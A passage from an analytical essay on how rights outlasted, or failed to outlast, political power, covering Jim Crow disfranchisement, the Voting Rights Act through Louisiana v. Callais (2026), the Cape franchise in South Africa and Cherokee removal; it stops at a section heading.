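When Black men lost the vote, they almost automatically lost their places on juries too, because states such as Louisiana and Mississippi chose jurors from among registered voters. Louisiana's constitution also let nine of twelve jurors convict in many felony cases, so that white jurors could outvote the few Black jurors who might remain. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Strauder* that a law could not explicitly exclude people from juries because of their race still stood, but it gave defendants very little protection.

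Black schools survived with much less money. According to the economic historian Robert Margo, Alabama spent about as much on each Black pupil as on each white pupil in 1890, and less than a third as much in 1910. In Louisiana, the ratio fell from about half to about a sixth.

Naidu compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state line to find out how much of this came from disfranchisement. The counties probably had similar soil, crops and white racial attitudes, but one state had often restricted voting before the other. Each poll tax or literacy test reduced the number of teachers per Black child by 10 to 23 percent and had no significant effect on white schools. Farmland values rose by 3.5 percent, although 4 percent of the Black population left.

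Naidu calculates from these results that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their annual income while landowners gained 12 percent. The school results are more reliable than the income figures, which depend on a model of how wages, migration and land prices affect each other. He also cannot rule out that other state laws from the same years explain part of the difference. Still, the rise in land values suggests that planters had a financial reason to keep Black men from voting.

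Althoff and Reichardt followed Black families through the census from 1850 to 1940 and compared people whose ancestors were freed a few miles apart, on either side of a state border. Enslaved people could not choose where they lived, so the comparison could not be skewed by ambitious families having settled on the better side. By 1940, families freed in Louisiana had 1.2 fewer years of schooling than families freed just across the border in Texas. Such gaps appeared only from about 1880, and they were larger where the two states' laws differed more. A third of all Jim Crow laws, 283 of them, dealt with education.

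Protection from lynching depended on sheriffs and jurors who often sympathized with the mob. Lynchings of Black people peaked in the 1890s, and the Tuskegee Institute counted 161 Black victims in 1892. Over half of Louisiana's lynchings between 1900 and 1931 took place in seven mainly Protestant parishes, six of them in the north of the state. Medina cites the historian Adam Fairclough, who credits the Catholic Church with slightly softening white racism in southern Louisiana. He may be right, but most Black Louisianans also lived in the north, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference between the two regions.

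### Forced labor after slavery

Southern states rented prisoners to mines, railroads and plantations under a system called convict leasing, which fell within the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for punishment. In 1850, when slaveholders rather than the state punished enslaved people, nonwhite people made up 2 percent of Alabama's prisoners. By 1870 they made up 74 percent. Companies had less financial reason than slaveholders to keep workers alive, because they could lease another convict when one died. Louisiana's 1898 constitution phased out leasing, and Alabama, the last state to end it, did so in 1928. Many states then put prisoners to work on state farms and road gangs.

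Other employers used debt to keep workers from leaving. Under this system, called peonage, a worker who owed money had to keep working for the lender until he had paid it off. Congress had banned peonage in 1867, but Alabama got around the ban by making it a crime to take an advance on wages while intending to quit. The law treated quitting as evidence of that intent. Alonzo Bailey, a farm worker, took a $15 advance on a year's contract and left after little more than a month. A court sentenced him to pay $30 and costs, or to serve 136 days of hard labor if he couldn't.

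In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down the law because a state may not use criminal punishment to make people work off a debt. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had written the 1903 opinion rejecting Jackson Giles's suit, dissented. Georgia and Florida kept enforcing similar laws until the 1940s.

### Rights that held

Despite this, no Southern state restored slavery. No employer could sell a worker or a worker's children. Black couples could marry, which the law of slavery had never allowed, and their children could inherit from them. But Southern states banned marriage between Black and white people.

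Black people could also leave. States made this harder with vagrancy laws, enticement laws that punished employers for hiring away each other's workers, and laws against recruiters from other states. But families kept moving, first within the South and then out of it, and by the late 1960s six million Black people had left the South.

Black farmers owned around 16 million acres by 1910. About a quarter of the South's Black farmers owned land by then, while only 7 percent of Black household heads had owned any in 1870. Black farmers' holdings kept growing during the two decades in which they lost the vote. This is hard to reconcile with the bleakest of the three accounts of rights and power, under which property rights should have weakened along with the vote.

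### Why land was safer than the vote

Competition among employers explains part of the pattern. Planters needed laws to stop them from hiring each other's workers because they would not refrain voluntarily. This competition also kept some Black schools open. North Carolina's school superintendent warned in 1910 that taking away what little schooling Black people had would drive them out and cause "a complication of the labor problem". In Lowndes County, Alabama, about a hundred Black farmers reportedly stayed because of the good schools. Black parents who could no longer vote still had some leverage because they could leave to work elsewhere.

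But planters' need for labor cannot explain why Black farmers kept their land. A family with its own farm no longer had to work for a planter, as Thaddeus Stevens had hoped, so planters had a reason to oppose Black ownership.

A better explanation is that secure title was useful to everyone. A Black buyer usually bought from a white seller who wanted to be paid, and borrowed from a white lender who wanted the farm as security. If courts had stopped honoring Black owners' deeds, those mortgages would have lost their value, and the deeds of white people who later bought the land might have too. For decades before the Civil War, most states had also denied free Black people the vote, but Althoff and Reichardt report that their legal property rights were respected in most cases.

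This protection covered land that Black families had bought piece by piece from willing sellers. It had not protected the 40,000 people settled under Sherman's order, whose land powerful people wanted back. Property rights also could not stop a mob from driving an owner away or make a white neighbor sell to a Black buyer.

Some Black Southerners also had a white employer or patron who would speak to the sheriff for them. Naidu, drawing on work by the economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, notes that employers could offer this protection in place of higher wages because Black people had so little security without it. It helped individuals, but a patron who paid lower wages this way had no reason to want the law to protect everyone.

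The rights that failed had mostly required white officials to do something, such as count a ballot, summon a juror, pay a teacher or confront a mob, while the surviving rights to marry, move and own property mostly required them to leave people alone. Freedom from forced labor does not fit this pattern, since it failed even though it required only that others leave workers alone. The difference is that employers and state treasuries made money directly from violating it.

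Northern opinion also mattered, because most white Northerners had come to accept disfranchisement but not slavery. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt's administration prosecuted Alabama planters for peonage but did not challenge Alabama's new constitution. Even the peonage enforcement was half-hearted. John Pace, the best known of the planters, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years, but he never served the sentence, and Roosevelt pardoned him in 1906.

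## 1915 to 2026: how the unused amendments were revived, and how the Voting Rights Act was cut back

In 1915 the Supreme Court first used the Fifteenth Amendment to strike down one of the devices Southern states had used to keep Black men from voting. Oklahoma had copied the grandfather clause so that its new literacy test would exclude Black men but not white men. In *Guinn v. United States*, Chief Justice Edward White, a Confederate veteran from Louisiana, wrote for a unanimous Court that the clause's only possible purpose was to get around the amendment. Federal prosecutors had charged two Oklahoma election officials under a conspiracy section of the Enforcement Act of 1870 that Congress had never repealed.

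The ruling added very few people to the voter rolls. Most Southern grandfather clauses had already expired. Oklahoma replaced its own in 1916 with a law that registered everyone who had voted in 1914 and gave everyone else twelve days to apply or lose the vote for life. The Court did not strike that law down until 1939. *Black Progressivism and the Progressive Court* (2021) describes how scholars disagree about *Guinn* and the other rulings of the 1910s that favored Black litigants. Some libertarians think the Court's belief in freedom of contract put a real check on racism, while modern progressives call the rulings brief exceptions that changed nothing. The progressives are right about the immediate effect on voting, at least. But the NAACP, a civil rights organization founded in 1909, filed its first Supreme Court brief in *Guinn*, and its lawyers kept bringing cases for decades.

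One of those cases ended the white primary. Lonnie Smith, a Black dentist in Houston, sued after officials refused him a ballot in a Democratic primary, and he won by eight votes to one in *Smith v. Allwright* (1944). The Court had allowed the same exclusion in 1935, but seven of the nine justices had joined the Court since. Owen Roberts, who had written the 1935 opinion, dissented and complained that the Court's rulings were becoming like a railroad ticket "good for this day and train only".

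*Smith* did far more than *Guinn* to increase Black registration, which rose in the South from roughly 3 percent of adults in 1940 to about 12 percent in 1947. Texas had no literacy test, so once the party could not turn Black voters away, those who had paid their poll tax could vote. In Mississippi and Alabama, registrars could still fail anyone they liked, and Black registration hardly rose. The war also contributed. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), dates the first rise in Louisiana's Black registration to the years when Black soldiers came home.

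In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court unanimously held that segregated public schools deny equal protection. A year later, it told lower courts to proceed "with all deliberate speed" but set no deadline. Most Southern school boards did nothing. Ten years after the ruling, about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

Voting lawsuits went almost as slowly. In Dallas County, Alabama, whose seat is Selma, the Justice Department spent four years in court and twice proved discrimination, but Black registration rose only from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black adults. On March 7, 1965, Alabama troopers clubbed and tear-gassed people marching out of Selma for the right to vote, and the television networks showed the film that night. Eight days later President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights law, and he signed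 the Voting Rights Act on August 6.

### How the Voting Rights Act worked

The Voting Rights Act's formula covered any state or county that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults were registered or fewer than half voted in that month's presidential election. The formula did not name the South, but it covered Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Virginia and part of North Carolina. The act suspended the tests in those places immediately, without a lawsuit.

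Next, it let the federal government do the registering. The Attorney General could have federal examiners sent to a covered county if he received twenty credible complaints from it or judged that examiners were needed. The examiners interviewed applicants and listed everyone who met the state's remaining requirements, such as age and residence. Local officials had to add those names to the rolls. Objections to a name went to a federal hearing officer and then to a federal appeals court, so a sheriff or state judge could not block a registration. The government could also send observers to watch the voting and the count.

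Examiners started work within a week of Johnson's signature. They went to only a minority of the covered counties, but local registrars elsewhere knew examiners could come, and many began to enroll Black applicants themselves. Black registration in Mississippi rose this way from under 7 percent to almost 60 percent by 1967. Kagan cites an estimate that almost as many Black people registered in six Southern states in the five years after 1965 as in the century before.

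The last part of the system, preclearance, applied to new election rules. Under the earlier civil rights acts, a state that lost in court could adopt a new rule that the court's order did not cover, and use it for years while the lawyers brought another case. The Voting Rights Act required covered states and counties to get federal approval before changing any election rule, even the location of a polling place. They had to send the change to the Attorney General or go to a federal court in Washington, and show that it had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying or abridging the vote because of race. The Attorney General had sixty days to object. Because officials could not use a new rule until it was approved, delay no longer helped those who were keeping Black people from voting and instead worked against them.

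North Carolina is a good test case because the formula covered some of its counties but not others. The political scientist Adriane Fresh compared the two groups and found that coverage raised Black registration by 14 to 19 percentage points.

Officials who could no longer keep Black people from voting looked for ways to make their votes count for less. A city with a white majority could abolish its council districts and elect every member citywide. A legislature could "crack" a Black community by dividing it among several districts with white majorities, or "pack" it into one district when it was large enough to win two. Lawyers call these tactics vote dilution. Preclearance covered it in some places, and Section 2 of the act banned racial discrimination in voting nationwide.

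In 1980 the Court made Section 2 very hard to use. Mobile, Alabama, was 35 percent Black and had never elected a city commissioner whom Black voters preferred, but the Court rejected a suit by Black voters because they had not proved that the city meant to discriminate. Private plaintiffs filed 60 vote dilution suits in the year before the ruling and 10 in the year after. Congress responded in 1982 by rewriting Section 2 to cover rules that "result" in members of a racial group having less opportunity than others "to elect representatives of their choice". It added that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its numbers.

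Courts then ordered many new districts where Black or Hispanic voters were a majority. According to Brookings' *Callais decision threatens to stall diversity gains in House* (2026), the number of non-white members of Congress rose as these districts spread. The House never had ten Black members at once in the century after the Civil War, but by early 2026 it had 63.

### Why the revival came when it did

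One explanation for the revival is that Black Americans had gained leverage. In 1910 about nine in ten lived in the South, where few could vote. By 1960 four in ten lived outside the South, many of them in large industrial states that decided presidential elections. Harry Truman ordered the armed forces to desegregate in July 1948, less than four months before an election in which he needed Black votes in Illinois and Ohio. Both parties now had reason to compete for Black voters, who in 1870 had been useful to a Republican Party that could win without them.

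Black Southerners also found leverage that did not depend on voting. They made up about three-quarters of the bus passengers in Montgomery, Alabama, and when they stopped riding in December 1955, the bus company lost most of its income. But the boycott alone did not make the city government give in. It ended after a year, when the city had to obey a federal court ruling against segregated buses, which the Supreme Court had upheld.

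The legal scholar Derrick Bell, who had worked on school cases for the NAACP's legal arm, offered a harsher explanation in 1980. He argued, in his theory of interest convergence, that the interest of Black people in equality "will be accommodated only when it converges with the interests of whites". He thought white leaders in 1954 wanted to win allies in Asia and Africa against the Soviet Union, keep the loyalty of Black veterans, and industrialize the South. The Justice Department had told the Court much the same about foreign policy in its 1952 brief in *Brown*: "Racial discrimination furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills".

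Bell's theory is hard to test because white Americans have many interests, and a defender of the theory can nearly always find one that a given reform served. The same problem applies to the bleakest account of rights and power. The narrow Cold War version of Bell's theory can be tested, but it fits the record only moderately well. *Smith v. Allwright* came before the Cold War, and in 2006, fifteen years after the Soviet Union collapsed, Congress renewed preclearance for another 25 years by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 390 to 33 in the House.

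A third explanation is that white Americans changed their minds. In surveys by the National Opinion Research Center, about three in ten white Americans supported integrated schools in 1942. By 1963 more than six in ten did, though among white Southerners the share was about three in ten. So the Voting Rights Act needed a national majority willing to overrule white Mississippians rather than persuade them first. Holmes had said in 1903 that this was the only real remedy.

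Between 1940 and 1965 leverage and belief grew together, as they had faded together in the 1870s, and the two are hard to separate. Selma involved both. The marchers could not have forced Alabama to do anything, and the film of the attack on them affected Congress because many viewers already thought they were right. But many of those viewers' representatives also had Black constituents, which gave them a reason to worry that Grant's party did not have in Ohio in 1875.

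### Whether courts and the old text mattered

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts can almost never produce major social change without help from the other branches. His best evidence is school desegregation. For ten years after *Brown*, the courts acted nearly alone, and almost no desegregation took place in Southern schools. In 1964 Congress let federal officials cut off money to segregated school districts, and in 1965 it greatly increased school funding, so those districts had substantial federal money to lose. By the 1972–73 school year, 91 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Rosenberg also looked for signs that *Brown* had inspired the civil rights protests and found very few.

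The historian David Garrow replied that Rosenberg had missed the evidence in Montgomery. Four days after *Brown*, Jo Ann Robinson, who led a Black women's political group in the city, wrote to the mayor warning of a bus boycott. On the first night of the boycott, Martin Luther King Jr. told the crowd, "If we are wrong, the Constitution of the United States is wrong." Michael Klarman, the legal historian who doubts that the Court could have helped Giles, thinks *Brown* mattered mainly because it enraged white Southerners. In his account, they elected defiant politicians, television showed those politicians' police attacking peaceful marchers, and the North finally supported strong laws.

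Rosenberg is right that courts could not enforce their rulings alone, but he separates the effects of courts and Congress too sharply. Much of the jump in school integration came after 1968, when the Court told school boards to produce plans that would work immediately. Federal officials also relied on the courts' rulings to decide which districts to cut off from federal funds.

This debate is mostly about courts. The best evidence that the amendments themselves added something is how hard it would have been to pass them again. In 1965 thirteen states could have blocked a new amendment, and the eleven former Confederate states were only two short of that number. The one voting rights amendment that did pass in those years, the Twenty-fourth (1964), banned only poll taxes, and only in federal elections. Because the Fifteenth Amendment already gave Congress the power to enforce it, Johnson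 could get a far stronger measure, the Voting Rights Act, passed as an ordinary law.

The old statutes helped too. In 1964 a group of Klansmen, with help from a deputy sheriff, killed three civil rights workers in Mississippi, and the state charged nobody with murder. Federal prosecutors used the conspiracy section of the 1870 act, the same one as in *Guinn*, and in 1967 an all-white jury convicted seven men. The legal text had done very little for the people who lived between 1900 and 1940. It still had some value after decades of disuse, but only to people who had gained power by other means. It made their victory easier and may have brought it sooner.

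### Shelby County and Brnovich

Shelby County, Alabama, challenged preclearance after Congress renewed it in 2006 and kept a formula based on registration and turnout in 1964, 1968 and 1972. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), five justices held that Congress could not use such old data to treat some states differently from others. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that by 2004, 76 percent of Black Mississippians had registered, compared with 72 percent of white Mississippians. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that ending preclearance because it had worked was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

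The Court struck down only the formula that selected the places subject to preclearance. Preclearance is still in the statute, but without a formula it applies almost nowhere. Congress could write a new formula. The House passed a bill to do so in 2021, but the Senate did not.

Some states acted immediately. Texas announced within hours that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked under preclearance. North Carolina soon passed a law that required photo identification, cut early voting and ended same-day registration. A federal appeals court struck that law down in 2016 because it targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision". Preclearance would have stopped the law before anyone voted under it, but the court challenge took three years, and the state held the 2014 election under much of the law.

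The effect on turnout is disputed. Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White found no significant fall in Black and Hispanic turnout in the places that lost preclearance, compared with places that never had it. Kevin Morris and Michael Miller concluded in 2024 that the ruling had widened the gap between white and non-white turnout. The effect is hard to measure partly because campaigners in these places worked harder after 2013, and people who are angry about a new rule may make a special effort to vote. Turnout can therefore hold steady even when a rule makes voting harder. Steady turnout is still strong evidence against the fear that Black voting would collapse as it had after 1890, when the collapse in Louisiana took less than a decade.

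Section 2 still covered the whole country, but in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021) the Court made it harder to use against rules about casting a ballot. One of the Arizona laws in that case made it a crime to collect and deliver another person's mail ballot, with some exceptions. The Court upheld the law six to three in an opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, which *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering* (Bomboy, 2026) briefly summarizes. Alito told judges to consider how large a burden a rule imposes, whether such rules were common in 1982, and what other ways of voting the state offers. He also considered preventing fraud a strong reason for a rule. Kagan wrote in 2026 that no Section 2 suit against a restriction of this kind had succeeded since *Brnovich*.

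### Louisiana v. Callais

About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, and the state has six seats in the House. In 2022 its legislature drew a map in which Black voters were a majority in one district. A federal judge ruled that the map probably violated Section 2, because the state could have drawn a second such district. The legislature then drew the second district itself so that it could choose the shape. The new district ran 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge and avoided the seats of three prominent Republicans, including the Speaker of the House. Another group of voters sued, arguing that the new map was a racial gerrymander because the state had sorted people into districts by race.

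On April 29, 2026, the Court agreed with them by six votes to three. Alito, again writing for the majority, held that a state may use race in drawing districts if Section 2 requires it, but that Section 2 had not required this district. Louisiana therefore did not have a good enough reason to use race, and the map violated the Fourteenth Amendment.

To reach that result, the majority changed the test for vote dilution that the Court had set in *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986).

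| What challengers must show | Under *Gingles* | After *Callais* |
|---|---|---|
| The group could be a majority in another reasonable district | A sample map that follows ordinary rules, such as compactness | A sample map drawn without using race, which also meets all of the state's lawful goals, including its political ones |
| The group votes together, and the white majority usually defeats its candidates | Voting patterns by race | Voting patterns by race that party loyalty cannot explain |
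| The whole situation gives the group less opportunity | Evidence including past discrimination and its lasting effects | Mainly evidence of intentional discrimination today |

Alito began with the words "less opportunity than other members of the electorate". A Republican in a Democratic district also has little chance of electing his preferred candidate, and nobody has wronged him. Alito reasoned that a voter is entitled to whatever chance results when the state draws its map using lawful criteria, and that a minority voter is entitled to "nothing less and nothing more". Helping one party counts as a lawful criterion for this purpose because the Court decided in 2019 that federal judges cannot hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering.

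Alito's constitutional argument was that the Fifteenth Amendment bans only intentional discrimination, and that Congress may enforce that ban but not enlarge it. If Section 2 outlawed maps just for their effects, he wrote, it would protect a right that the amendment does not contain. The Supreme Court therefore read Section 2 to apply only when the evidence strongly suggests that a state discriminated on purpose. Alito denied that this requires proof of what legislators were thinking. If a computer following a state's own criteria produced many maps with Black-majority districts, and the state rejected all of them for no good reason, that would be enough.

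He also argued that conditions had changed since 1986. Black voters had turned out at higher rates than white voters in two of the last five presidential elections. In 1986 white and Black Southerners mostly belonged to the same party, so party could not explain a map that hurt Black voters. Now most Black voters are Democrats and most white Southerners are Republicans, and Alito thought Democrats could use Section 2 to win seats by describing a partisan complaint as a racial one.

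Kagan's dissent starts with an imaginary state. A round district in the middle is 90 percent Black and votes Democratic, while the surrounding districts are 90 percent white and vote Republican. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and attaches each to a white district, so Black voters can no longer elect anyone. Before the ruling, she wrote, this was the clearest possible violation of Section 2. Under the new test, the state can say that it wanted six Republican seats. No map with a Black-majority district could meet that goal, so the challengers lose at the first step.

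Kagan argued that Congress had settled the question in 1982, when it rejected a test of intent because officials can nearly always give another reason for their actions. The Fifteenth Amendment gives Congress the power to enforce it, and the Court had held since 1980 that Congress could use that power to ban discriminatory effects. In 2023 the Court had applied the old test to Alabama and refused to change it. She also rejected the argument from changed conditions, because under the old test fewer suits can succeed as neighborhoods integrate and voting becomes less divided by race. She noted that the number of successful suits had fallen in every decade since 1982.

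Alito did not deny that a state could carry out Kagan's plan, but he answered that splitting a community because of its party is lawful, even if regrettable. The two justices disagree about whether harm to Black voters counts as racial when the motive is partisan, and about whether Congress or the Court decides that. The two motives are hard to separate historically. The Southern Democrats who disfranchised Black men in the 1890s wanted both to preserve white supremacy and to get rid of Republican votes. Kagan's worry about proof also has a precedent in *Williams v. Mississippi*, where the Court upheld Mississippi's voting rules because they did not mention race. The comparison with that period is limited, though, because Mississippi's rules kept Black men from voting at all, while the people in Kagan's six slices could still register, vote, and help choose governors and senators.

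### The new maps and the 2026 election

President Donald Trump had been urging Republican states to redraw their maps since 2025, and Texas and North Carolina had already done so. After *Callais*, other Republican states began redrawing districts they had kept while Section 2 seemed to protect them. Florida's legislature, already in special session, approved a new map on the day of the ruling, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Tennessee followed in May. Memphis had been the core of a district that was 62 percent Black, and NPR's *How predominantly Black areas in 6 states have been split up* shows the city's area divided among three districts, none of them more than a third Black. Opponents argued that race was part of the motive, but a panel of three judges declined to block the map two weeks before the primary (Lieb and Schoenbaum 2026, *Federal judges allow new Tennessee congressional map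 that splits majority-Black district*).

Louisiana's legislature passed a map with one Black-majority district at the end of May (OPB, *Louisiana lawmakers pass a congressional map to dismantle a majority-Black district*, 2026). The Supreme Court let Alabama return to a 2023 map even though a lower court had found it "tainted by intentional race-based discrimination", which the *Callais* majority said the law still forbids. This gives some support to Kagan's prediction that the new test would protect very few districts. However, South Carolina's senate voted down a map aimed at the state's one historically Black district, according to the Legal Defense Fund.

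These maps are the clearest recent example of protection that depends on enforcement. Louisiana drew its second district only because it expected a court to impose one, and removed it a month after the Supreme Court said no court could. Cox (2026), testifying to the Senate in May, called *Callais* the end of a "three-part evisceration" of the act that began with *Shelby County*. The majority would answer that nobody lost a right, because Section 2, correctly read, never promised those districts. Whether 2026 belongs with the failures of the 1890s depends partly on which reading of Section 2 is correct, and election results cannot settle that.

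The effect on who sits in Congress is easier to measure. The day after the ruling, Michigan Public's *Supreme Court paves the way for largest-ever drop in Black representation* (2026) reported that at least 15 House districts between Louisiana and North Carolina were at risk. The largest recorded drop in the number of Black members was four, after the 1876 election. In November 2026 the number fell by three, to 60, according to NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026), partly because of ordinary retirements and members running for other offices.

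Democrats did well across the country, and Black turnout in the South was high. Shomari Figures kept his seat in Alabama, although the lower court had found that candidates preferred by Black voters had "zero chance" in the redrawn district. Don Davis held a redrawn seat in North Carolina, where two other Black Democrats won districts that white Republicans had represented for years. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *The Status of the CBC* (2026) reports that the districts of 19 of the caucus's 58 members changed, nine of them in ways that endangered the member or the seat. Forty-five of the 58 won again. Cleo Fields, who held Louisiana's second Black-majority seat, did not run.

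One good Democratic year is weak evidence that these seats are safe. The Republican election lawyer Jason Torchinsky told the Washington Examiner, in *Supreme Court's Louisiana redistricting ruling poised to wipe out House Democrats*, that he expects more changes before 2028 and larger ones after the 2030 census. But Black voters in 2026 still had the vote, which Black voters in Mississippi had lost by 1900, and in Georgia they used it to protect their districts. The Republican governor had planned to propose a new map. In November Georgians elected Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Black Democrat, to succeed him, and he announced that he would not call the legislature back to redraw the map.

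## Other groups whose rights outlasted their power: the Cape, the Cherokee, India's princes and white farmers in southern Africa

The American record comes from one country with one constitution, so it cannot show on its own which patterns in rights and power are general and which were peculiar to the South. Four other cases help distinguish them. The Cherokee and Black voters at the Cape never ruled the states that made them promises. India's princes and the white farmers of southern Africa had been rulers, and they bargained for guarantees as they gave up power.

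### The Cape franchise

Britain abolished slavery in the Cape Colony in 1834, but made the freed people work for their former masters as "apprentices" until 1838. In 1853 the colony received its own parliament, and men of any race could vote for it if they occupied property worth £25 or earned £50 a year. William Porter, the attorney general, told nervous white settlers that he would "rather meet the Hottentot at the hustings" than "in the wilds with his gun upon his shoulder". "Hottentot" was the colonists' word for the Khoikhoi, the Cape's indigenous herders, some of whom had joined a rebellion in 1851. So the franchise came partly from principle and partly from fear of men who could still fight.

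As the colony took over more Xhosa land in the east, African voters began to decide close elections. *African Resistance to the 1887 Parliamentary Voters' Registration Act* (Visser, 2022) attributes the pressure to exclude them mainly to the Afrikaner Bond, a party of Dutch-speaking farmers. Its members were prejudiced against Africans, and they also believed that African votes kept many English-speaking politicians in parliament. Southern Democrats also had both racial and electoral motives.

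The methods were similar too. Most Africans held land communally, and an act of 1887 stopped counting such land toward the property qualification for voting. Xhosa opponents called the act *tung' umlomo*, "sewing up the mouth". In 1892, two years after Mississippi adopted its constitution, Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who was then prime minister, raised the qualification to £75 and added a literacy test. In 1894 his Glen Grey Act set up individual plots for African families but excluded that land from the qualification, whatever its value. LSE's *Cecil Rhodes distorted politics in South Africa long before apartheid* (2023) calls Rhodes an "early adopter" of such tools.

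These laws did less damage than Mississippi's. Historians used to write that 30,000 Africans lost the vote in 1887. Nyika and Fourie (2020), in *Black Disenfranchisement in the Cape Colony, c.1887–1909*, counted African surnames on the voters' rolls and found that the true number was much smaller. A count of surnames will miss some African voters with European names, but it is better evidence than the old figure. African organizers had also answered the 1887 act by registering men who still qualified. By the time of a convention in 1908, African and Coloured men made up 22,784 of the Cape's 152,221 voters. ("Coloured" is the South African term for people of mixed ancestry, including most descendants of the Cape's slaves.)

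That convention planned the union of the Cape with three other colonies, where almost no Black man could vote. The Cape's delegates could not extend their franchise to the rest of the country, but they got a guarantee for it in the Cape. The guarantee was section 35 of the South Africa Act of 1909, which is printed in Hansard (1909), the record of British parliamentary debates. No law could disqualify a Cape voter "by reason of his race or colour only" unless two-thirds of all members of both houses agreed to it in a joint sitting. Section 152 protected section 35 by the same rule, so lawyers called section 35 an entrenched clause.

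Britain could also enforce the clause. *Responsible government in the Dominions*, a legal treatise of the period, explains that any bill to take away voting rights would have to go to London for approval, and that a British minister, Lord Crewe, had hinted that the king might refuse it. Some people at the time thought such a bill had little chance of passing anyway. Britain gave up most of its power over South African law in 1931.

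White politicians first weakened the Cape vote without changing the clause. In 1930 Parliament gave the vote to white women only, which South African History Online describes as part of Prime Minister J. B. M. Hertzog's larger attack on Black male voters in the Cape. In 1931 Parliament dropped the property and literacy tests for white men and kept them for everyone else. Because neither law disqualified anyone, Parliament could pass both without a two-thirds majority.

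Hertzog had tried to remove African voters directly in 1929, but fell short of the two-thirds majority he needed because the main white parties disagreed. Most of the two parties merged in 1934, and in 1936 a joint sitting of parliament voted by 169 to 11 to move the Cape's African voters, about 11,000 men, to a separate roll on which they could elect three white members. African voters at the Cape had kept their rights for as long as white politicians were divided, which resembles David Hume's observation that women gained rights where they could break the confederacy of men.

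They lost their right to buy land at the same time. A 1913 law had barred Africans from buying land outside reserves, which then made up about 7 percent of the country. But it made an exception where the ban would stop a Cape man from qualifying to vote, and in 1917 the country's highest court held that the ban therefore did not apply in the Cape. Parliament closed this exception in 1936. The right to buy land in the Cape had been safe only because of the vote, whereas Black farmers in the American South kept their property rights for decades after they lost the vote.

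#### The Coloured vote

The National Party, which won the 1948 election on a platform of apartheid, or strict racial separation, wanted to remove Coloured voters too. It lacked the required two-thirds majority, so in 1951 it used ordinary majorities to pass the law, relying on a 1937 ruling that courts could not question how Parliament had passed an act. Four Coloured voters sued. In *Harris v. Minister of the Interior* (1952), the Appellate Division, the highest court, abandoned its earlier ruling and unanimously declared the law void.

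The government then created a "High Court of Parliament", made up of members of Parliament, which reversed the judges' decision. The judges, again unanimously, struck down the new court too. The government still insisted that they were wrong, but it obeyed them, and Coloured men voted in the general election of 1953. It obeyed partly because, if it had held the election on an illegal roll, the courts might have thrown out the results for the whole Cape, including the National Party's own seats there.

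In 1955 the government found a way to get around the clause while formally complying with it. It enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed how provinces chose senators, which gave the National Party 77 seats. It also raised the number of judges who heard such cases from five to eleven. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid after it ended, quotes the lawyer John Dugard calling this process "ingenious and devious". In 1956 a joint sitting of Parliament removed Coloured voters from the common voters' roll with the required two-thirds majority, and the enlarged court upheld the change by ten votes to one.

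The clause and the courts that enforced it protected Coloured voters for another five years. Nobody restored slavery at the Cape, but until 1974 South African law made it a crime for servants and farm workers to break a labor contract.

### The Cherokee

The Cherokee lived in the southern Appalachians, in what are now Georgia, Tennessee, Alabama and North Carolina. In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States "solemnly guarantee[d]" them all the land they had not ceded. The promise suited a government with a small army, since some Cherokee were still at war with American settlers, and Spain and Britain were close enough to arm the Cherokee. By the 1820s Britain had stopped supporting Native nations against the United States, and Spain had given up Florida. Georgia's population grew from about 83,000 in 1790 to 517,000 in 1830, while about 16,500 Cherokee lived in the Southeast in 1835.

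American officials had urged the Cherokee to farm like their white neighbors and adopt written laws, and many did. In the 1820s a Cherokee silversmith, Sequoyah, completed a writing system for their language, and in 1827 they adopted a constitution modeled on the American one. They started a newspaper the next year. The richest ran plantations, and Cherokee owners held about 1,600 people in slavery. None of this made them safer in Georgia. The constitution showed that they intended to stay, and Georgia's legislature responded by extending state law over Cherokee territory and barring the Cherokee from testifying against white people. In May 1830 Congress authorized President Andrew Jackson to negotiate the removal of Native nations to the west. The House passed the bill by 102 votes to 97.

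Georgia also made it a crime for white people to live on Cherokee land without a state license. A missionary, Samuel Worcester, refused to get one, and a Georgia court sentenced him to four years' hard labor. The ruling in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) was a complete legal victory for the Cherokee. Chief Justice John Marshall held that they were a distinct community in whose territory "the laws of Georgia can have no force".

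Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision had "fell still born". A more famous remark attributed to him, that Marshall could now enforce his own decision, is probably an invention. The Court had ordered only Worcester's release, and its term ended before Georgia refused. Jackson also wanted Georgia's support in a dispute with South Carolina, which was threatening to defy a federal tariff. Georgia's governor freed Worcester in January 1833, which ended the case. By then the state was giving Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery.

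In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee without authority from their government signed a treaty that gave up the whole homeland for $5 million and land in the west. The elected chief, John Ross, sent the Senate petitions with more than 15,000 names, nearly the whole nation. The Senate approved the treaty with one vote more than it needed, so on paper the United States kept its promise not to take Cherokee land without a treaty. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of those who had not left, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 people died in the camps or on the way.

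#### Whether removal served American interests

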